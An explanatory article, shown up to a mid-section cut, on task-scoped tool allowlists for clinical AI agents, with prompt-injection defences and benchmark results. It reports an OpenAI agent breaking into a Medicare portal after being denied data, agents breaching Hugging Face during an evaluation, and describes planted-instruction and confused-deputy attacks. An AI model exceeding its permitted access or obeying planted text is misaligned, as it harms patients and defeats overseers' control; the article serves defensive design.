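# Task-scoped tool allowlists for clinical decision-support agents, and calls that fall outside them

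## What a clinical agent's tool allowlist is and what it guards against

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. The older kind runs on fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. A clinical decision-support agent does similar work with a language model, which chooses tools, calls them and uses the results to decide what to do next. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as a laboratory lookup or an order form. A task-scoped allowlist names the tools the agent may use for one task, so that software outside the model can catch a call to anything else.

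*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes an agent asked to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment against blood clots). The agent retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring programme, which used to take several separate systems or a clinician's own effort. The article is a viewpoint and the agent is an illustration, but it gives a fair idea of how many different tools an agent can use in response to one sentence from a doctor.

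### How an agent reaches a patient's record

A language model on its own only produces text. To connect it to other systems, developers give it tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the arguments the tool expects. The model can then write a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments, for example `read_labs` with a patient number and a date range. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the cycle repeats. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on privacy in tool calls, cites a figure of 5 to 20 calls for a single request.

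The model can propose a tool call, but a control outside the model has to decide whether the call should run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on agents in general computing, insists on this separation.

In a hospital, the most sensitive tools open the electronic health record, which holds a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results, notes and scans. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging that data. It defines a format for each type of data, such as prescriptions or laboratory results, and lets other software request them over the web. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, lists FHIR among the things medical agents connect to. On the agent's side, an MCP (Model Context Protocol) server publishes a list of tools with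 descriptions, which a connected agent can discover and call. If a hospital put an MCP server in front of its FHIR interface, `read_labs` would appear to the agent as one more tool.

This makes connecting tools easy, which is a problem because neither FHIR nor MCP specifies which of the available tools a given question needs. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

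### Ten tools and one question

Take an agent with ten tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_medications` | Lists the patient's current drugs |
| `read_labs` | Returns laboratory results |
| `read_notes` | Opens clinicians' notes |
| `read_imaging_reports` | Opens the written reports on scans |
| `check_interactions` | Checks drugs against a database of known interactions |
| `calculate_dose` | Works out a dose for this patient |
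| `search_guidelines` | Searches treatment guidelines |
| `draft_order` | Prepares an order for a clinician to sign |
| `message_patient` | Sends the patient a message |
| `export_record` | Copies part of the record to another system |

A clinician asks whether a patient can take clarithromycin, an antibiotic, with her current drugs. The agent has to find out what she takes and whether any of it interacts with clarithromycin. It needs two tools for this, `read_medications` and `check_interactions`. These form the baseline, which is the set of tools the agent may use for this task. The baseline excludes all eight other tools, although a hospital would presumably label `export_record` as riskier than `search_guidelines`.

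An out-of-baseline call is a call to a tool that is not in the current baseline. The term covers both legitimate and illegitimate calls, because the baseline itself can be wrong. A baseline that includes a tool the task does not need is an over-grant, and one that lacks a tool the task needs is an under-grant. With an under-grant, an agent doing its job properly will eventually make an out-of-baseline call.

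How the software responds to the call is a separate decision. Stopping a legitimate call is over-blocking, and letting an unwanted one through is under-blocking. The software can also escalate the call, holding it until a person or a second checker decides. In observe-only mode, it logs what it would have blocked but blocks nothing.

### Four reasons for the same call

Suppose the log shows that the agent, halfway through the clarithromycin question, called `read_labs`. That tool is outside the baseline. Why did it happen?

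Perhaps the clinician made a follow-up request, which is a further request by the same clinician in the same conversation. For example, she may have read the first answer and then typed "how are her kidneys?" The agent is doing what she asked, but the baseline still describes her previous question.

A new need can also arise from a tool's result, without her typing anything new. Suppose the second tool, `check_interactions`, returns a warning that matters only for patients with poor kidney function. The agent now can't answer the original question safely without a laboratory result, and nobody could have been sure of that when the task began.

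The model may also have made a mistake. Language models pick wrong tools and fetch irrelevant data. A mistaken `read_labs` call usually won't harm the patient, but it puts her lab results into a conversation where they weren't needed.

The remaining possibility is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text planted in the data it reads for an instruction. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that an attacker could hide such text in clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere. With the clarithromycin baseline the agent never opens the notes, but a medication entry from another hospital can carry a free-text comment, where an attacker could also hide an instruction. The paper is a viewpoint and reports no such attack on a hospital. The demonstration it cites for this kind of injection used web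 pages and emails.

Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues describe a case from office software in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. The service can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

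All four explanations produce the same log entry, a call to `read_labs` outside the baseline. A hospital that treats this entry as proof of an attack will obstruct its own clinicians, probably often, but allowing every such call would make the list pointless. The tool's name isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, so the person or program deciding has to look at what the clinician typed and what earlier tools returned. A call to a tool on the list can also result from an attack. For example, planted text could get the agent to call `read_medications`, which is in the baseline, for a different patient.

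### Access by role and access by task

The baseline follows a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which held that every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason holds even without an attacker, which matters for a clinical agent because its ordinary mistakes may well outnumber the attacks on it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the same rule to agents and uses the assigned task to determine which privileges are essential.

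Strict least privilege would give a nurse access to one chart for one purpose and withdraw it a minute later. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure agent design, lists healthcare among the sectors where a much coarser method is prevalent, role-based access control, which gives people permissions according to their role. Clinicians don't write down a task before opening a chart, so the system has no stated task to match permissions to, and their work changes by the minute. A role stays the same for years, so an administrator can maintain it, but it has to cover everything its holder might need on any shift. Surapani and colleagues call roles administratively simple and too coarse for deciding on individual calls.

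An agent's work, unlike a nurse's, begins with a question the clinician has typed, so software can derive an allowlist for that question alone before the first tool call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for this kind of access, with permissions that match the user's current goal and expire afterwards. Under this approach, an agent should infer helpful steps without giving itself new authority.

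A question such as "Can she take clarithromycin?" states a goal but mentions no tools, so a person or program has to translate it into a list of permissions. Over-grants and under-grants are largely errors in that translation. Surapani and colleagues treat this gap between what a user means and what a system can enforce as one of the field's unsolved problems.

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority. By that measure, the ten-tool agent without a baseline has authority to export a patient's record the whole time it is answering a question about an antibiotic.

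*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends restricting tools by both role and task. The role sets a lasting outer limit, called the role ceiling, which is the widest set of tools an agent or user in that role may ever receive. The task's allowlist then falls within that limit. For example, an agent that serves hospital pharmacists might never get `message_patient`, whatever the question. The case for combining the two is a design argument about agents in general, without measurements from hospitals.

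### Five levels at which to limit an agent

A list of tools is only one way to limit an agent. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels, which the clarithromycin question can illustrate.

- Tool inventory: which tools the agent can see. For this question, two of the ten.
- Invocation: whether the current step needs the tool. `check_interactions` makes sense once the drug list has come back and very little sense before.
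- Argument: what goes into the call. `read_medications` should run for this patient and for nobody else.
- Data returned: how much of the result reaches the model. It needs drug names and doses, and could do without the free-text comments.
- Delegation: what a second agent receives when the first hands it part of the work. A helper that only looks up interactions has no need to open the record.

The baseline limits which tools the agent has and is set separately for each task. Surapani and colleagues warn that cutting the inventory alone leaves every remaining tool as powerful as before, so a baseline also needs argument checks. Limiting the inventory can still block data theft, which is hard to prevent otherwise, because stealing data with an agent generally takes one tool that reads and another that sends. The clarithromycin baseline contains neither `message_patient` nor `export_record`,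 so if the software enforces the baseline, the agent has no tool for sending the record to an outsider. Planted text in the drug list could still spoil the answer the clinician gets.

Goh and colleagues recommend that health systems use a similar gate, which checks whether each requested action falls within the model's permitted scope and blocks it if not. Actions such as changing a record or making a referral would also need a clinician's approval. They did not test this arrangement. Researchers have tested other methods, mostly on general agent benchmarks, which yield two basic figures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of legitimate test tasks it completes. An agent with no permitted tools would do very well on the first and fail on the second, so neither figure means much alone. Surapani and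 colleagues would also measure false denials, delay and the burden on users, and they note that the field has not agreed on how to evaluate these mechanisms.

### Agents that exceeded their task in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

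According to OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities, the model got the server to run commands that it submitted through the portal's public reporting interface, and it did not need to log in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the delay. The government responded in November by announcing plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*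 (2026).

This agent was an internal OpenAI system, not a clinical decision-support agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The case is relevant because the task was ordinary. Somebody asked for research on spending, and the agent treated a restriction as an obstacle to get around.

A tool allowlist probably would not have stopped it. The instructions went in through a public web interface, and an agent researching public spending plausibly needs a tool for sending web requests. If the agent used such a tool to reach the portal, any sensible baseline would have included it, and the problem was in the arguments the agent passed to it. Tools as narrow as `read_labs` leave much less room for this than a general web tool. Fortune (2026) describes a second case, also outside medicine, in which OpenAI agents breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face,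 a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation.

### How much clinical agents do on their own

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians, researchers and a nurse practitioner. Nearly all of them said that current clinical agents need continuous human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One clinical AI researcher described the agents as "0% autonomous", with a physician always in the loop. A biomedical engineering professor described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, though the clinician still reviews its settings before they take effect. The interviewees saw the most success in documentation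 and administrative work such as billing, where errors seemed less likely to hurt anyone.

This is modest clinical evidence. The researchers interviewed twenty people, some of whom they found through other interviewees, about what they had seen. The last interview took place in December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care, but one participant said more cautiously that he did not know of any that makes a clinical judgment by itself. Fan and colleagues, who searched the literature up to July 2026, found that it still consists mostly of public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments, so there is little to check the interviews against.

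An agent still needs an allowlist when a physician is in the loop, because the physician reviews the recommendation or signs the order but does not ordinarily watch each lookup that went into it. Dinc and Ardic observe that current clinical agents mainly gather information and prepare work for a human decision. Those are the calls that people are least likely to check. If the agent reads a patient's psychiatric notes while answering a question about an antibiotic, the answer on the clinician's screen may look the same as if it had not read them.

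## Writing a baseline for each clinical task

A hospital can write its baselines by hand in six steps:

1. List the tools the agent really has.
2. Label each tool by risk.
3. Name the tasks clinicians will bring to the agent.
4. Assign to each task the tools it needs.
5. Set a role ceiling above the tasks.
6. Have clinicians review the result.

Software can also predict which tools each request will need as it arrives, but it still requires the inventory and the labels. Researchers have tested the inventory step fairly thoroughly, though mostly on non-clinical tools. There is hardly any direct evidence on how to choose the tasks, so that step is based on reasoning.

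### Listing the tools that exist

The people who built an agent may not know all of its tools. An MCP server can publish a new tool after the agent goes live, and documentation goes out of date. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline extractor that builds the list of tools before deployment.

The extractor starts from the agent's main script, follows imports and configuration files, and collects everything that looks like a tool definition. If the code is missing, it uses the agent's own description of its tools. The tools it finds are only candidates, because code often contains functions that the running agent can't call.

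The extractor then tests each candidate tool. A language model writes a request that names the tool and should trigger it, and the extractor runs the agent on that request in a controlled environment. The execution trace, a log of the functions that ran with their inputs and outputs, shows whether the tool exists. The extractor also writes a new description of the tool from what it observed, and whoever assigns tools to tasks will rely on these descriptions. Finally, the extractor suggests tools it may have missed and tests those too.

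Betser and colleagues tested the extractor on 500 agent configurations, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools for tasks such as web search, email, database queries and mathematics. Precision was 1.0, so every tool the extractor listed existed. Recall was 0.997, so it missed about three real tools in a thousand. It also scored perfectly on EHRAgent, which answers questions about health records and was the only clinical agent in the test.

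The probing was essential. With code analysis alone, precision fell to 0.357, so most of the tools the extractor listed did not exist. Traces without a starting list had a recall of only 0.152, because most tools never show up if nobody knows to ask for them.

When the researchers deleted 10 of the 20 tools from the extracted list to imitate outdated code, the search step raised recall only from 0.5 to about 0.6. When they also gave it a checklist of tools to look for, recall stayed above 0.93 however many tools they had deleted. The checklist named all 20 tools, which made the test easier, but the result suggests that a hospital should ask its integration team for a list before trusting a scan. The probing has to run on a test system with invented patients, because a successful probe of `message_patient` sends a message.

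For a realistic clinical inventory, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, give 17 tools for an agent that runs a simulated emergency department:

- Five tools observe. They return the patient tracking board, patient summaries, order histories, complete patient records and event logs.
- Eight tools act. They order tests, medications, procedures and consultations, discharge, admit or transfer a patient, and carry out a history and physical examination.
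- Four tools control the simulator, for example by moving time forward.

Seventeen tools are few enough to review in an afternoon, but some of them are very broad. The simulator's catalogue holds 6,888 orderable items, of which 5,823 are medications, and a single tool can order any of them. A baseline that includes this tool permits both paracetamol and morphine. The tool that reads complete patient records is just as broad. A hospital with tools like these should split them before labelling them, or plan on strict argument checks.

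### Labelling each tool by risk

The usual method labels a tool high-risk if it changes something outside the agent and low-risk if it only reads. Betser and colleagues use this split by default. The split makes sense for most office work, where an agent can repeat a bad search but can't take back a payment.

The read/change split was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Labelling every tool low-risk sharply raised the attack success rate, while labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduced utility. Swapping the two labels made both figures worse. So the labels matter, and the read/change split suits that kind of work.

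The default split does not account for the privacy of patient data. Seven of the ten tools in the clarithromycin example only read or calculate, so `read_notes`, which opens a patient's private history, would get the same label as `search_guidelines`, which opens a published document. If the wrong person sees the history, the patient is harmed even though nothing in the record changed.

A version of this problem appears in the AgentDojo results, where one planted instruction told the agent only to visit a website, which it could do with a low-risk reading tool. This attack succeeded in about half of its attempts across 21 tasks, while only three to five attacks succeeded across the other 606 attacked tasks. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving medical records can itself be high-risk, and they leave the risk labels to each organisation's policy.

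A hospital therefore needs to ask whose data a tool returns as well as what the tool changes. Three labels cover the ten tools reasonably well:

- Reference: `check_interactions`, `calculate_dose` and `search_guidelines`, which open no record and change nothing.
- Patient read: `read_medications`, `read_labs`, `read_notes` and `read_imaging_reports`.
- Change or send: `draft_order`, `message_patient` and `export_record`.

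Some hospitals will want a stricter grade for `read_notes`, because free text can contain almost anything, including planted instructions. A tool's label also depends on where it runs. If `search_guidelines` queries an outside website, it counts as a tool that sends data, because the agent could include a patient's name in the query.

### What HIPAA requires of read tools

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, sets a "minimum necessary" standard for patient information. The details are in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* on eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. A hospital must identify which classes of staff need access, which categories of information each class needs, and any conditions on that access. It must then make reasonable efforts to keep access within those limits. Where the standard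 applies, the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified needing all of it.

According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department, the minimum necessary standard does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment. This exception can easily be mistaken for one that covers everything a treating clinician does, but it leaves out uses, the term for staff working with information their own hospital already holds. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the department, recommended leaving the exception as it was.

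Uses still need a role-based policy, but it can be broad. For example, HHS says a hospital can let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed. The policy must state this explicitly and justify it, but nobody has to review each use.

When `read_notes` opens the hospital's own record for a treating doctor, the hospital generally needs a role policy that covers the access, and that policy may already allow the whole record. A tool that requests records from another hospital for treatment generally falls under the treatment exception. So does `export_record` when it sends records to a specialist who will treat the patient, but not when it sends them to an insurer for payment. The same `read_labs` call may serve either treatment or a billing audit, and the exception doesn't cover the audit. Each task in the baseline should therefore have a stated purpose as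 well as a name.

HIPAA therefore doesn't require a separate allowlist for every clinical question. A two-tool baseline for the clarithromycin question is stricter than HIPAA requires, and a hospital would adopt it for security and good practice. The regulation refers to "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce, so it is unclear whether an agent counts. The cautious approach is to give the agent no more access than the clinician it works for.

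### How broad a task should be

A single task called "medication review" would have to cover at least five different jobs, which the hospital could instead define as separate tasks.

| Narrow task | Tools |
|---|---|
| Check a new drug for interactions | `read_medications`, `check_interactions` |
| Adjust a dose to kidney function | `read_medications`, `read_labs`, `calculate_dose` |
| Compare the drug list with the notes | `read_medications`, `read_notes` |
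| Compare treatment with a guideline | `read_medications`, `read_notes`, `search_guidelines` |
| Prepare a changed prescription | `read_medications`, `check_interactions`, `draft_order` |

The single broad task needs every tool in the table, which is seven of the ten. For the clarithromycin question, this gives the agent five tools it doesn't need, including `read_notes` and `draft_order`. If clinicians ask for each of the five jobs once, the broad baseline grants 35 tool permissions in total, compared with 13 under the narrow baselines.

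But the narrow version only works if the system matches each request to the right task, and clinicians don't phrase their questions to suit a task list. "Is this dose still all right with the new antibiotic?" fits two of the five tasks. If the system picks the interaction check, the agent has no access to the dose calculator or laboratory results, both of which it would have had under the broad task. Narrow tasks also make follow-up requests harder to handle, since a clinician can cross three task boundaries in three sentences.

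Whether to split or merge tasks depends mostly on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies by tool. An unneeded `search_guidelines` does little harm, so there's not much reason to keep two tasks that differ only in that tool, but `draft_order` is a good reason for a separate task. A sensible rule is to split a task when its parts need tools with different risk labels, and to merge tasks that differ only in reference tools. AgenTRIM's run-time part works similarly, keeping all low-risk tools available and restricting high-risk ones to the step that needs them. However, its results come from AgentDojo, where "low-risk" included every tool that reads data.

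### Experts and logs as sources

Somebody then has to decide which tools each task needs. A group of clinicians can write the allowlists from their knowledge of the work, or an engineer can derive them from logs of the tools agents or clinicians have used.

Logs are easy to collect, and they record what people do, which often differs from what they tell a committee. They also record bad habits. If the agent used to open the notes for every question because nothing stopped it, a baseline taken from its logs will include `read_notes` for every task. Calls made by mistake, or during a successful attack that nobody noticed, will also look necessary.

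The opposite problem is that a baseline built from logs can omit tools that are rarely needed. If one interaction check in 200 needs an imaging report, the chance that 100 logged checks include no such case is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. Even with thousands of logged checks, an engineer who drops tools that appear in fewer than 5 per cent of them will drop the imaging tool. This is a serious flaw because the unusual case in medicine is often the dangerous one.

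Experts can include a tool in a baseline for a case they have seen only once, and they also forget things. Yuan and colleagues warn that their hand-written library of treatment knowledge may omit rare presentations.

The same study indirectly compares the two methods. Its agent works from an operating manual written by people. The researchers had a second agent read the logs of completed shifts and rewrite the manual, making an edit only when the same failure had appeared in at least three patients. On the six groups of simulated patients whose logs it had read, the new manual raised the average score from 3.81 to 4.08 out of 5. On four new groups, the score barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.82. The study tested a manual rather than a tool list, with one run per group, but the result is what one would expect if the lessons an agent draws from logs apply mostly to the patients in them.

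It is probably better to have experts write the baseline and then use the logs to check it. If the logs show frequent calls to a tool that the experts left out, they should review some of those cases to decide whether the calls were needed. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess tool selection less consistently than accuracy, so a hospital can't expect to find the answer in the literature.

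Some tools also need to be paired with another. A hospital might decide that the agent may never use `draft_order` without `check_interactions`, so every task that includes the first tool must also include the second. Betser and colleagues tested three such pairings with 1,000 generated queries. When the required safety tools were missing, their system blocked the tools that depended on them. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for using the working tools was 0.834, compared with 0.981 when the safety tools were present.

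### The role ceiling and the stated intended use

The baseline for a task is the set of tools that the task needs and the role ceiling allows. If the ceiling excludes a tool the task needs, the agent starts a job it can't finish, so it's better not to offer that task to that role. A hospital can base its first draft of the ceiling on the role policy it already has under HIPAA.

Asclepius divides its work among three subagents, which are separate model calls, and gives each a limited set of tools, similar to a ceiling. One subagent assigns patients to rooms, another commits discharge and admission decisions and requests consultations, and the third places missing orders. The system scored 3.67 out of 5 for critical actions when the subagents could use these tools, and 3.41 when they could only give advice. Yuan and colleagues did not test subagents with all 17 tools, so the effect of the limits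 on performance is unknown.

A commercial product has another outer limit, its stated intended use. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US medical device regulator issued on 29 January, explains when such software counts as a medical device. A software function falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
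- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An agent's tools affect whether it meets the first criterion, which depends on the kind of input. `read_imaging_reports` returns a radiologist's text. If a different tool lets the model interpret the scan itself, that function is a device function. A routine blood pressure reading at a visit is generally not a pattern, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are. `message_patient` raises a different problem, because an agent that uses it to send its own treatment advice is no longer making recommendations to a professional.

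JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal bulletin on the guidance, warns that a product's functionality, as well as its labelling and claims, can trigger oversight. A company that sells an interaction checker should therefore compare its task list with its intended-use statement and account for any tool that doesn't fit. Where a product mixes device and non-device functions, FDA assesses the device part. Keeping image tools in a separate task may make that boundary easier to show. A baseline that never grants an image tool is some evidence of a narrower use, but leaving the tool out of the product is stronger evidence, because anyone with the right access can edit a baseline.

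Instructions to the model are weaker still. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within non-device limits drawn from the earlier FDA guidance, then presented emergencies such as sepsis and stroke. All of GPT-4's responses and 52 per cent of Llama-3's broke the limits by suggesting specific diagnoses or treatments. Both models are now old, and the test used only text. The models broke the limits without calling any tool, so an allowlist that keeps an agent away from a scan can't stop it from writing a diagnosis.

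### Three tasks for clinicians to review

The hospital now has a draft it can show to clinicians. For three tasks and the ten example tools, it might look like this.

| Task | Tool | Risk label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a new drug for interactions | `read_medications` | Patient read | The check needs her current drugs |
| Check a new drug for interactions | `check_interactions` | Reference | Compares the new drug with the current ones |
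| Adjust a dose to kidney function | `read_medications` | Patient read | Gives the drug and its present dose |
| Adjust a dose to kidney function | `read_labs` | Patient read | Gives the kidney function result |
| Adjust a dose to kidney function | `calculate_dose` | Reference | Works out the new dose |
| Send a patient her test result | `read_labs` | Patient read | Gives the result to send |
| Send a patient her test result | `message_patient` | Change or send | Delivers it |

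The reviewers should include people who do each task every week, and they will need real cases to consult, especially unusual ones. Asking them whether the list is right is less useful, because they tend to say yes, than asking what they looked up the last time a case went badly and whether the agent could have looked it up with these tools.

A pharmacist would probably object that the baseline for the interaction check omits `read_labs`, which the agent needs for warnings about kidney function. Adding it would expose laboratory results during every interaction question, though many don't need them. Without it, the agent would make an out-of-baseline call whenever such a warning comes up. Either choice is defensible, and a kidney clinic would presumably add it. The hospital should record the reason for its choice so that whoever revises the baseline after deployment doesn't mistake a deliberate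 omission for an oversight.

Sending a test result needs the closest review, although it uses only two tools. It is the only one of the three tasks that combines a tool for reading patient data with a tool for sending it. The task requires both tools, so the reviewers should ask for a check that the arguments in both calls refer to the same patient, and for a clinician to approve the message before it is sent.

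## Predicting the tools a request needs

With hand-written baselines, someone still has to match each question to a task, and clinicians' questions often fit two tasks or none. Software can instead predict the tools directly by giving a language model the clinician's question and the tool catalogue, and asking which tools the agent will need. For the clarithromycin question, the model should return `read_medications` and `check_interactions`, which become the baseline before the agent starts work. The baseline stays the same for the whole request unless the software narrows it at each step or predicts again when the clinician asks something new.

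The model must predict the tools before the agent opens the record, using only the question and the hospital's own tool descriptions. An instruction planted in a medication comment can still affect what the agent tries to do later, but it can't add a tool to a list that already exists. The drawback is that the model has to guess at needs that only the record would reveal.

None of the measurements in this section are clinical. They come from office, banking, travel and computer-administration tasks.

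### AgentDojo's tool filter

The simplest predictor is a tool filter. The model gets a short instruction to list the tools relevant to the user's task, and the agent then runs with only those tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter on GPT-4o. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four suites, with 11 to 28 tools in each suite. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attacked cases.

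The filter reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted from 47.7 per cent without a defence to 7.5 per cent. The agent also completed slightly more of the users' tasks while under attack, 56.3 per cent compared with 50.0. The filter works well here because many of the users' tasks in the benchmark only involve reading something, while the attacker wants to send something.

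The filter fails when nobody can plan the tools in advance because one tool's result determines what to do next, as with the interaction warning that matters only for patients with poor kidney function. It also fails, even with perfect prediction, when the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17 per cent of the test cases. Sending a patient her test result has this second problem because its baseline has to include both `read_labs` and `message_patient`.

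Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a possible attack on longer conversations, which the benchmark didn't cover. An attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to wait until a later request makes the tool the attacker needs available.

### Does the filter reduce utility?

Two later papers seem to disagree about whether this reduces utility. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 6.5 per cent with no loss of utility. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* reports similar protection but substantial losses of utility in three of the four suites.

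Shavit, who works at the security vendor Silverfort, got the 6.5 per cent figure by re-scoring the published AgentDojo logs for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, using 76 of the 97 tasks. Because the figure comes from the original run, it can't count as independent confirmation. The other paper ran the benchmark again, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Suite | Tasks | Utility without filter | Utility with filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
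|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 87.5% | 68.8% | 49.3% | 15.3% |
| Slack | 21 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| Travel | 20 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 27.1% | 10.7% |
| Workspace | 40 | 77.5% | 65.0% | 26.7% | 2.9% |

With the suites pooled by task, the newer agent completed 80 of the 97 tasks without the filter and 68 with it, so utility fell from 82.5 to 70.1 per cent. In Shavit's figures for the older agent, utility rose from 67.1 to 69.7 per cent with the filter. Both agents score about 70 per cent with the filter, so the results differ almost entirely in how well each agent does without it.

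Neither paper explains this. One plausible explanation is that a task fails if the filter leaves out a tool it needs, however good the agent is. A weak agent would have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the filter's omissions lower its utility less than a better agent's. If that is right, filtering will block more otherwise successful tasks as agents improve, unless the lists improve too. But the samples are small, and Shavit's 95 per cent interval for utility with the filter runs from 59 to 80 per cent.

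The attack figures also come from older agents. In a pilot, Shavit ran a newer model, GPT-5.2, without any defence on 20 attacked cases. The planted text reached the agent every time, but the agent never followed it. With only 20 cases, the true success rate of the attack could still be as high as about 15 per cent, and the pilot used only one well-known attack. Still, a filter would probably prevent fewer attacks of this kind today than the 2024 results suggest.

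### Adding a plan to the list

Shavit also built a predictor in which GPT-5.2 writes a plan from the request and the tool catalogue. Shavit prompts the model to list only tools the request plausibly needs, because the system will block any others. The plans contained 4.1 tools on average.

Shavit compared these plans with the calls the older agent had made when nobody was attacking it. In 84.9 per cent of runs, the plans included every tool the agent had used. In the rest, they left out at least one, even though the much newer model that wrote them had been given the full catalogue. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since an agent that can't use one tool sometimes finds another way to do the job.

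A plan can also fix the order of the steps. In this approach, called plan-then-execute, the software sets the steps before the agent reads any data and then holds the agent to them. In Shavit's version, each step has its own permitted tools and can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. For the clarithromycin question, the agent could call `check_interactions` only after `read_medications` had run. An attacker could then use only the tools that the plan permits at that moment.

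To measure what each restriction adds, Shavit replayed the logged calls against the plans.

| Restriction | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call | Legitimate tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and order | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tool list and argument limits | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.9% |

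Requiring calls to follow a fixed order increased protection by 2.1 percentage points but blocked calls in another 12 per cent of legitimate tasks. It could block an agent for looking up clarithromycin's known interactions before reading the patient's drug list, even though either order is fine. Limiting the arguments, for example to the recipient named in the request, protected more and blocked no additional calls, but it doubled the share of tasks with a call somebody would have to review. These figures are rough because a replay can't show how an agent would react to a block.

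A stricter design keeps the planner from seeing tool results. Isolated agents make the calls, and the planner handles the results only as symbols, like the x in an equation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that planted text could still change the result itself. In their example, text planted in a hotel listing gets the hotel recommended. In a hospital, a planted comment could make a dangerous drug combination look safe.

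### A trained classifier under a role ceiling

For how often predictions are wrong, and in which direction, the most detailed numbers come from Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The system has three layers:

- A role ceiling, fixed for each department.
- A task classifier, which reads the request and predicts the permissions it needs.
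- Prohibition rules, which remove one permission when a risky pair occurs together, such as reading a database and making web requests.

The agent gets a permission only if the ceiling includes it, the classifier predicts it and no rule removes it.

The data set contains 600 requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, from a set of 15 that includes `database_read` and `email_send_external`. An expert who independently labelled requests agreed with these labels almost completely. Noyan used 500 requests for training and the other 100 for testing.

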